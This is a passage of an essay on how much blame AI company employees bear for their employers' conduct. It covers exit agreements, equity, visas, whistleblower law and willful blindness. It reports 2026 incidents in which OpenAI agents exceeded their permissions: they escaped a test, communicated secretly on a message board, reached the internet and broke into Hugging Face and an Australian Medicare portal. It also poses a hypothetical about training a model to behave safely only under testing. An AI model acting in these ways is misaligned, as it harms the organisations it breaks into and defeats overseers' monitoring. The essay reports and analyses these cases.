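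Volkswagen's first account of the scandal fits the idea much better than Liang's case does, since Liang understood the software and helped to make it work. Volkswagen executives blamed a "couple of software engineers", according to The Register's *VW Dieselgate engineer sings like a canary* (2016), until Liang's guilty plea showed that the conspiracy went back about a decade. Prosecuting Liang made it harder for the company to leave the blame with engineers, and his information helped prosecutors to charge Schmidt.

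That is the best argument for prosecuting junior staff, but it holds only if prosecutors use the evidence against people further up and if those who talk are rewarded. Cox gave Liang 20 months less than the maximum but more than prosecutors had requested, which may make other engineers slower to confess.

The other argument is deterrence. The acting US attorney said that Liang's sentence should make "automotive engineers and executives" think twice before knowingly breaking the law for an employer, according to the US Department of Justice. It probably does deter engineers, who can see that following instructions did not protect Liang. Executives might instead learn to avoid hearing the details, which laws such as Britain's Senior Managers Regime try to prevent.

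### A rule that everyone could read

Liang could not have claimed to be unsure whether the software was allowed. American law defined a defeat device, the company had to describe its emissions controls to the EPA, and he admitted he knew the agency would not certify the cars if it learned about the software. When a manager tells staff not to get caught, they can also infer that the act is forbidden.

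Most AI development has no comparable rule, so Liang's conviction is little help in deciding whether an engineer is to blame if she keeps working when she thinks her company is releasing a model too soon.

The Volkswagen case applies much more closely to an engineer whose director asks her to train a model to behave safely only when it is being tested, and then to help present the results to a government evaluator as typical. She would know the purpose of the deception and could expose it. Whether she had committed a crime would depend on the law where she worked, but being "merely an engineer" would be no better a moral defense for her than it was for Liang.

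## OpenAI's exit agreements: pay, equity and visas as barriers to leaving

James Liang's judge thought he should have given up his salary and his company-paid house. Staff at AI companies often have much more to give up, because they receive a large part of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. Equity vests in stages, meaning that staff gradually come to own it, and they usually assume that vested equity is theirs for good. In 2024, departing OpenAI staff found that the company did not treat it that way.

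### The exit papers

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI expected departing employees to promise never to criticize it. In a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, Vox said that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

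Vox then published some of the documents. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested shares, and some exit documents expired after seven days. One employee who asked for another week to study them got an email repeating the deadline. When another refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and told him he would be shut out of future share sales. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so holders could turn them into money mainly through the occasional sales it arranged. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

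Sam Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox found his signature on documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI's equity holding company wide power to take shares back. The signature proves that he approved the documents, though not that he read them. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later claimed in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a rival, and the judge declined to accept the brief his declaration supported. Even if Altman's account is true, it is a weak excuse, because a chief executive is responsible for finding out what his company threatens to do to its staff.

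### Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, with no authority over its strategy. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated on LessWrong that it was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have had roughly $350,000 left. He told readers not to worry about the family and said he had wanted to remain free to criticize the company, although he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

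One commenter asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another answered that someone who has promised not to criticize a leading AI company should not hold a senior post in AI safety, so signing would have kept him from some of his most useful work.

In the end he kept his shares, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese newsletter's summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former staff of AI companies. It rightly warns against portraying people like him as saints who gave up everything. But he should be judged on the choice he made when he expected to lose the money. The same goes for colleagues who signed. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, but those colleagues could not have known that it wouldn't.

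The terms penalized speaking out after leaving but not resigning itself, since someone who signed could keep all their vested shares. They are therefore a fairly good excuse for a former employee who kept quiet, but no excuse for a current employee who stayed. They probably also affected the people who stayed, because those people heard little from anyone who had left in protest, as was the case for Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos.

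Speaking out gave Kokotajlo more influence than he had as an OpenAI employee. According to 不懂经, he recalled that the company's leaders were good at listening to people, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. Six days after Vox's first report, OpenAI backed down.

### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to NBC Los Angeles. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to stop enforcing existing clauses, except mutual ones, in which OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed most of the former employees. I would guess mutual clauses are most common among senior people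 who negotiated their departures, and these people also know the most.

The change did not affect confidentiality agreements. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public without reprisal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the group's complaint that OpenAI had used aggressive tactics to keep workers from raising concerns.

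### What leaving costs in shares

OpenAI's threat concerned shares that people had already earned. Ordinary vesting, which is legal and very common, makes people who leave give up shares they have not yet earned. Typically, a grant vests in equal monthly parts over four years, but nothing vests until the employee has stayed for a minimum period called the cliff, traditionally one year. Some AI companies have shortened the cliff. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any stock vests, which is why Jacob Coxon, who resigned after four months, left with none.

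Suppose an engineer joins with a grant worth $960,000, of which $20,000 vests for each month she works. The table shows what she keeps and loses if she leaves, first at the original share price and then at three times that price.

| Leaves after | Price unchanged | Price tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, one-year cliff | Keeps nothing, loses $960,000 | Keeps nothing, loses $2.88 million |
| 10 months, six-month cliff | Keeps $200,000, loses $760,000 | Keeps $600,000, loses $2.28 million |
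| 30 months | Keeps $600,000, loses $360,000 | Keeps $1.8 million, loses $1.08 million |

If she leaves after the cliff, she loses G × (48 − m)/48 × v, where G is the grant's original value, m is the number of months she has worked and v is the current share price divided by the original one. Working longer reduces the loss, but a rising price can increase it faster. If the price has tripled by month 30, she would lose more by leaving then than on the day she joined.

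These figures overstate her loss, because the unvested shares are pay for work she has not done yet, and another employer would pay her for those months too. If a new company gave her $20,000 a month in shares, she would lose only G × (48 − m)/48 × (v − 1). At 30 months that is $720,000 if the share price has tripled and nothing if it hasn't changed. So her main reason to stay is the rise in the share price since she joined. Moving is also easier in California than in many places, because state law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

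An employee may tell herself that she will leave when her shares have vested. But companies often grant more shares every year, so she may always have some that haven't vested. If she does intend to leave, she should choose a date.

Staff at a private company can't use their vested shares to pay the rent until they can sell them. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list on the stock market within a year. Staff usually have to wait some months after a listing before selling, and then anyone with large vested holdings will find it hard to claim they can't afford to leave. Until they can sell, staff have a strong reason to stay quiet, since a public warning could lower the price of their shares.

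### Sixty days to find a sponsor

A worker on an H-1B visa, which American employers use to hire foreign specialists, risks losing both money and her right to live in the United States if she quits, because that right depends on a job with an employer that sponsors her. After she resigns or loses the job, federal regulations normally let her stay for up to 60 days, or until her authorized stay ends, if that is sooner. In that time she must find a new employer to file a petition for her, apply for another immigration status, or leave. She can start the new job once the employer has properly filed the petition, without waiting for approval.

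Her husband's and children's immigration status usually depends on hers. If she has to leave the country, he may lose his permission to work and the children may lose their places at school. A worker born in India may also have spent more than a decade in the queue for permanent residence. She can often keep her place if her employer's petition was already approved, but a new employer generally has to repeat most of the paperwork.

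In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. US Citizenship and Immigration Services said that October that the payment did not apply to people already in the United States if it approved their petition to change employers and extend their stay. A company that sponsors an engineer within the 60 days should therefore not have to pay it. If she runs out of time and goes home, and her visa is no longer valid, a company that wants her back might have to pay the $100,000, which few would do for a junior employee. The proclamation set the rule for twelve months, with the option of an extension. While it applies, an engineer who misses the deadline may have to leave the country permanently.

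She can avoid much of this risk by finding a sponsor before she resigns, which a well-known AI researcher could probably do in a few weeks. She has no time to do that if she refuses an instruction one evening and loses her job the next morning. So her visa is a better excuse for obeying a sudden order than for staying two years at a company she believes is endangering the public.

### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

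California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some AI staff a way to object without resigning. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs use. These developers may not punish a protected employee for reporting that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

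The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon qualifies. The data engineer in the hospital example probably doesn't, and a contractor would not. An older California law protects employees generally, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, and a company can make a dangerous decision without breaking any law.

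SB 53 also limits protection to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or posts on X, so it would not have covered Kokotajlo's public criticism.

For an H-1B worker the law may also be too slow. If her employer fires her illegally, she can sue and ask the court for temporary relief, but the 60 days keep running while she waits.

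Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reporting these dangers internally. Someone who is allowed to use it and trusts it to be anonymous can object while risking very little. She may still have a good excuse for not resigning, but that excuse does not justify saying nothing.

### When the cost excuses

In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether the consequence leaves a person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events. Vesting is usually an offer, because an engineer who leaves early misses out only on pay for work she hasn't done. OpenAI's exit terms were a threat, as they could take away what people had already earned. A threat excuses wrongdoing much better than an offer does, since nobody would say that a bonus forced someone to help cut a safety test.

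The distinction doesn't settle every case, because people make plans around expected income. But it explains why a rich researcher has the weakest claim. Suppose that if she left after 30 months, she would keep $1.8 million in vested shares and lose another $1.08 million. She would be less rich than she hoped, but her life would otherwise be much the same. The potential loss may explain why she stays, but it lowers her blame slightly at most. If she can't yet sell the vested shares, she has a somewhat better case, but with her skills she can find another well-paid job.

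She might say that she planned to give the shares away. An Anthropic employee has written that the company matches early employees' donations of equity three to one, up to half of what they hold, so charities could lose a great deal of money if she resigned. As a justification, this requires her to show that the gifts would do more good than her work does harm. That would be very hard to show if she thinks the work could contribute to a catastrophe, and the same argument would permit almost any well-paid wrong.

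The visa holder would suffer serious harm if she lost her home, her husband's job and her place in the residence queue, and she did not design the rule that ties them all to one employer. I think this substantially reduces her blame for staying in a job whose dangers are uncertain. It fully excuses her only in extreme cases, for example if she is a dissident who would face prison in her own country. Her excuse also depends on what she is asked to do. The Krupp judges weighed the danger a defendant faced against what he did to others. By that standard, the risk of losing her visa could excuse her for continuing routine work on a model, but not for falsifying a test result that a regulator relies on.

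The third person is a junior operations worker whose son needs expensive medicine. Federal law generally lets people who leave a job keep the company's health plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the entire premium, which can exceed $2,000 a month for a family. She could buy her own insurance instead, though it might not cover the same doctors or drugs. If leaving would interrupt her son's treatment, her plea comes close to necessity. She also has the least influence of the three, so she would be risking his health for very little. She has the strongest excuse, and she was the least responsible even before considering it.

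Antonin (2026), a software engineer, makes no such distinctions in *Good people refuse to do bad things*. He asks people at AI companies why they are still there, and tells those who stay for the salary to say so and stop making excuses. This is fair to the rich researcher but unfair to the operations worker, who also stays for the salary.

Some evidence suggests that such pressures are common in software. In *It's about Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had had at work, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Personal precarity, such as fear of losing an income, and employers' incentives limited what people could do about these concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get a concern resolved. The study relied on people's own accounts and did not focus on frontier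 AI companies, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI staff are trapped. It does suggest that telling engineers to speak up is of limited use if they lack the power to act together.

### Choices made earlier

People can also make themselves unable to leave. An engineer who takes on a mortgage that only her current salary can support will truthfully say two years later that she can't afford to resign. But if she already had doubts about the company when she signed, she is partly to blame for her lack of options, much as a willfully blind person is partly to blame for her ignorance. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to work for Anthropic, has said he will try to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave, and most highly paid staff could do the same.

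This argument is much weaker against the other two. The visa holder chose to emigrate, but probably years before she had any reason to worry about her employer, and the operations worker did not choose her son's illness. Even in the researcher's case, the argument is a reason to blame her for taking on the mortgage, and only indirectly for each day she keeps working.

### Staff who say equity would not hold them

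Some staff say money has little influence on them. In an online discussion of Carlsmith's move, an Anthropic employee with equity wrote that he did not notice the value of his shares affecting his judgment when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him, and said he was more worried about other pressures, such as his friendships, his secure, high-status job and the pleasure of being on the inside.

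He may be right about those. According to 不懂经, Kokotajlo recalled that after he left, a researcher told him he was nobody now and asked who would protect him. But a person can face both social and financial pressure, and only the financial pressure is easy to remove. A company could pay its safety evaluators entirely in cash, at the same total value as their colleagues' pay. They would still have friends at the company, but they would no longer lose a lot of money by recommending a delay.

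Equity can remain a problem after someone leaves. Coxon kept the OpenAI shares he had earned before joining Anthropic. When a Stanford professor asked why he had not given them up, he said, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. Holding the shares doesn't make his warnings false, and he was arguing against his financial interest, since a slowdown might well reduce the shares' value. But his position is morally awkward, because he still profits from a race that he says is gambling with people's lives.

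## The 2026 AI agent incidents: what lab staff knew

Jacob Coxon can't claim he didn't know about the danger, since he described it when he left Anthropic. Many of his former colleagues could say they knew AI was risky in general but didn't know that anything had gone wrong at their own company.

In June 2026, an AI agent (a model that can use software and take actions by itself) that OpenAI was running internally gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI intended neither incident. The company and others have since published enough dates to show roughly who knew what, and when.

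### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, the first warning anyone noticed came around 26 May, when an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The report doesn't name the team or describe what it did next.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to agents in a cybersecurity test and found them using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents had knocked out an internal service, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with some of the gaps closed and reported a flaw to its maker. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders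 responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed.

So the responders of 27 June had information that their leaders still lacked more than a week later. This reverses the usual plea, in which subordinates say their superiors withheld information from them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* instead states that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. That wording is a fair way to hold a company to account for what its employees see, but it is misleading about individuals, because one team's observation doesn't give everyone else at OpenAI the same knowledge.

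The on-call staff can't claim they didn't know the facts, although they may not have known what the other team had seen in May. They could recommend stopping the test, a far smaller sacrifice than resigning would be for an engineer. Their best excuse is that they misjudged how serious the activity was, at a time when nobody had seen agents carry out an attack like the one that followed. This only partly excuses them, because the test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also reported that the agents in the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available. An earlier response might therefore have changed what they learned as well as what they could reach.

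Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, after a new alert about its internal systems, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing for similar incidents. On 28 July it said it had found nothing else as severe, although the Medicare break-in had happened more than five weeks earlier. Its security team had documented that break-in by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

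OpenAI then waited 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

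| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| First warning anyone at OpenAI noticed | About 26 May | None reported |
| OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July, from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |
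| Who investigated | Hugging Face, OpenAI with outside advisers, and two research organizations | OpenAI and the Australian government |

The email to Services Australia said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) summarizes a later account that lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Either way, an agency that relied on the email would have underestimated what it needed to fix.

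Ignorance is a good excuse for OpenAI's staff up to the point when they found the record of the break-in. After that, whoever decided when and how to tell Australia knew what had failed and who the victim was. OpenAI has not said who made that decision. The analysts who wrote up the break-in may have had no say in the timing, but any of them could have asked whether anyone had told Australia yet.

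OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, while Altman stayed away.

### How much the outside investigators could check

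OpenAI invited METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

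The investigators did not examine what OpenAI's staff had known. Their scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting decisions.

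The account of who saw the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. The company had reason to present it carefully, because Alabama's attorney general had just subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI published several facts that embarrass it, which makes the outline more believable. The account lacks the detail needed to judge any individual, such as whom the May team told and how much the on-call staff knew about what that team had seen.

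### Knowing that AI is dangerous

A ferry steward knows that ferries sometimes sink, but not that someone has left the car-deck doors open tonight. Her general knowledge gives her a reason to ask about safety drills or work somewhere else, while knowing about the doors would give her a reason to stop the ferry from leaving. AI staff can also have one kind of knowledge without the other.

Plenty of evidence shows that lab staff know about the danger in general. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported much of what he said about the risk. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote,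 putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that the people developing AI think it could wipe out humanity, and that senior staff worry about this more than junior staff do. In his view, the companies carry on because they are under commercial pressure and fear that less responsible rivals would get ahead.

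If Marks is right, the people with the most authority would also be the ones who most clearly foresee a disaster, so none of them could say that the warnings had never reached them. Some of Milgram's participants could say that an expert had assured them the shocks were harmless, but a junior engineer whose senior colleagues publicly give a one-in-ten chance of extinction has no such assurance.

Marks's claim is only one manager's impression. He did not cite a survey, and he works at a company that presents itself as unusually worried about safety, where worried people may be more likely to stay and be promoted. Coxon described OpenAI differently, saying that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risk well but felt locked in a race. He had worked at both companies, though for only four months at Anthropic.

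Coxon's remark about OpenAI does not give its staff much of an excuse. Someone who read the warnings but never thought hard about them can't plead ignorance, any more than a driver who read that his tires were worn. A researcher who examined the arguments and rejected them has a better defense. She can say she judged the risk to be small, though the strength of that defense depends on how good her reasons were.

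### What companies keep from their own staff

There is much less evidence about who knows of particular failures. OpenAI reported that only a small number of its staff used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The rest of the company would have had little chance to notice what it was doing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a practice called information tenting, and that during the development of an earlier model, o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space.

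OpenAI had a commercial motive for its secrecy rules, because it feared that rivals would copy its methods. The Manhattan Project had a different motive for its secrecy, which also kept most workers from learning what they were making. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it set out to hide the agents' behavior from its own leaders. But the effect on staff can be similar, because a rule that stops an engineer from taking a training method to a competitor may also stop her from hearing that a test has gone wrong.

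No public evidence shows how many employees at any frontier AI company can read its incident reports, or how often restricted access has kept a safety problem from someone who could have fixed it. Fear could also keep staff from sharing information. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team that autumn for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In a letter, they wrote that talk about the firings was making colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The three were defending themselves, so their letter is weak evidence about the mood of the whole staff.

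### Willful blindness

An employee may also deliberately avoid learning the facts. The US Supreme Court set out a test for this in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A manufacturer had copied SEB's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a person is willfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The law can then treat him as if he knew. The Court rejected a looser standard under which ignoring a known risk would have been enough.

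Suppose that an AI company tests a model over a weekend and the model gets onto the internet without permission.

Ravi manages the testing team. On Monday a colleague tells him that the logs look as if the model escaped, and he thinks she is probably right. The model is due for release on Thursday. He cancels the meeting where she was going to show him the logs and asks her not to send them until Friday. Ravi is willfully blind, because he believed the model had probably escaped and arranged not to see the evidence, so he can't later excuse himself to the board by saying that nobody had confirmed the escape.

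Helen keeps the company's computers running. She notices unusual traffic and thinks the model probably caused it, but she has another deadline and doesn't look into it. She shares Ravi's belief, but all she has done to avoid the truth is fail to pursue it, so the test, read literally, doesn't cover her. She is still to blame, much like a tenant who smells gas in the stairwell and tells no one.

Joel prepares training data on another floor. He left university six months ago, has no access to the tests and assumes that someone competent is watching them. He doesn't suspect an escape and hasn't avoided learning about one, so he isn't willfully blind.

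Even if Joel agrees with Hubinger that AI could well kill everyone within a decade, the result is the same. A chance of a little over 10 percent is not a high probability, and a future catastrophe isn't a fact he could confirm by opening a file. The test is useful for events that have already happened, such as an escape or a shortened safety test, but a general fear about AI doesn't count as guilty knowledge.

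Going by the published facts, the on-call staff at OpenAI were not willfully blind either. They looked into the alert and learned much of what was happening, but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### A duty to ask

Helen's case shows that the law leaves a gap. David Luban, with the philosophers Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, argued for a stricter moral standard in *Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy* (1992). They start with a version of the problem of many hands, in which an organization divides knowledge so finely that no member knows enough to be blamed.

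They answer that workers in such an organization usually do know that they see only part of what it does. Someone who takes part anyway risks helping with a wrong she can't see. She can reduce the risk by finding out more and telling others what she has learned. On this view, an employee whose organization keeps her ignorant acquires duties to inquire and to share information, and if she neglects them, her ignorance no longer fully excuses her. She is to blame for the earlier failure, much as a driver who skips an eye test can be to blame for an accident he didn't see coming.

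The obvious objection is that this asks too much of junior staff. Joel can't read the test logs, might not understand them, and could lose his job if he went looking for restricted files. If each of a company's thousands of employees investigated every project, little work would get done, and many would come away falsely reassured anyway. The duty also seems to fall on the wrong people, since executives, not Joel, decide who may see what. Oak Ridge's plant workers had an even stronger objection, because they had no lawful way to find out.

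The objection is convincing against a duty to investigate that applies equally to everyone, but much weaker against one that grows with a person's rank, the clues she has and how safe it is to ask. Joel could reasonably ask his manager one question, such as whether staff outside the testing team would hear if a model escaped. If the answer is no, he has learned something about the company without breaking any rule. Helen has a specific clue and should report it that day. Ravi's job is to know, so he should have asked for the logs even if nobody had mentioned them.

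The duty to pass information on is also less demanding than the duty to investigate. The team that saw OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May only had to make sure that someone with authority over the tests understood what it had seen. Its members may have tried to do this, but OpenAI has not said whom they told. If they did warn someone, much of the responsibility moves to the people who received the warning.

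### Responsibility for one module

Some staff don't ask because they think the question belongs to someone else. David Gray Widder and the anthropologist Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Engineers build AI systems from modules, self-contained pieces of software that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Many of those interviewed did not think it was their job, or in their power, to answer the questions in guidelines for responsible AI. They tended to leave these questions to whoever had built the previous module or would build the next one.

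Modularity is good engineering, since nobody could build a large system if they had to understand all of it. It becomes a problem when people divide responsibility along the same lines as the code. No one has to hide anything from the engineer in this case. She might be able to get the information by sending a short message, but she doesn't ask because she regards it as another team's business. Her excuse is worse than Joel's, though more understandable than Ravi's.

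The study is small, and it concerned software that passes between organizations more than teams inside one frontier company. But OpenAI's response on 5 July fits the pattern. Responders treated the trouble largely as a fault in an internal service, and they handled that fault well, repairing the service and reporting the flaw. The agents' behavior was a different kind of problem, and the tests restarted before the people in charge had understood it. OpenAI later wrote that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it may take several specialist teams. The company did not blame modular thinking, and the responders may have been short of time.

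OpenAI has since adopted a rule that its safety, security and research teams should pause an agent's activity if they get an urgent alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A responder who is unsure no longer has to prove that something is wrong before stopping a test. The rule makes it harder for her to claim later that she didn't know enough to act, but she can also cite it if a manager complains about the delay.

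## Staff letters, resignations and dismissals in 2026: how much influence staff have

Under OpenAI's new rule, a responder can stop a misbehaving agent without a manager's approval, but nobody below the executives can stop the training or release of a whole model this way. Staff can still write letters, resign, criticize their employer in public or withhold work that few others can do, and many tried these methods in 2026. How much they achieved affects how much blame staff bear, because "my part was too small to matter" is a much weaker excuse for people who could have changed what their company did.

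### The letter that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors left the board.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites this as one sign that researchers hold more power in AI companies than chief executives do. But the staff sided with their chief executive and their largest investor against a small board. Because of Microsoft's offer, they risked little by threatening to leave, and a planned sale of their shares might have collapsed if they had done nothing. Staff who object to a risky release usually have the chief executive and the investors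 against them, and the release may raise the value of their shares.

OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of the letter's signers, but not 700 of them in a week, so "someone else would have done it" can be untrue of a workforce as a whole even when it is true of each member.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI fired them, that 394 OpenAI employees also signed.

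The signers of the 2023 letter had threatened their own board. The 2026 petition appealed to the government and contained no threat to leave, which made it much easier for a chief executive to sign. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would take over if it paused alone. A slowdown that bound everyone was consistent with that argument, and supporting one required nothing of Amodei before it took effect.

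Asking for a rule that covers all AI companies is a sensible response to risks caused by competition between them. An employee who signed a letter asking for one and kept working could say that stopping alone would achieve little. But that argument doesn't apply to a problem her company could fix by itself, such as a shortened safety test.

OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September, Altman and Amodei both endorsed the idea of pacing, and Altman promised outside evaluators lasting access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. The petition may have helped bring about these steps, but so did the Hugging Face attack. Two months later, the coordinated slowdown had still not happened.

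### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had no authority at either company. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He told his bosses at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to a safety job there, but decided that even that would feel like "being complicit in the race".

He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days and credits it with getting three senators with opposing views on AI to back the same bill. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) quotes him saying that moving fast and fixing things later "works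 for a photo sharing app" but not for AI.

It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever were all far better known than he was when they left large AI companies, and The News International suggests that none of them had a comparable effect on Congress. Coxon spoke soon after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which had shocked him too, and weeks after the petition. Senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public, which made him much harder to dismiss as a disgruntled newcomer. His influence depended on what many other people had done, so an engineer thinking of resigning can't know beforehand that her resignation will change nothing.

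Anthropic did not visibly slow down. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Coxon stood outside its offices, where protesters were calling for a ban on models that can build their own successors. "The only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action," he told AFP, quoted in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). By then he had also changed his mind about his OpenAI shares and promised to give their value to AI safety groups.

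### Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson had more influence inside his company than Coxon did. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes him as the leader of the whole Safety Systems team. But it also lists someone else as a former head of Safety Systems, so he may have led only the group that wrote the reports.

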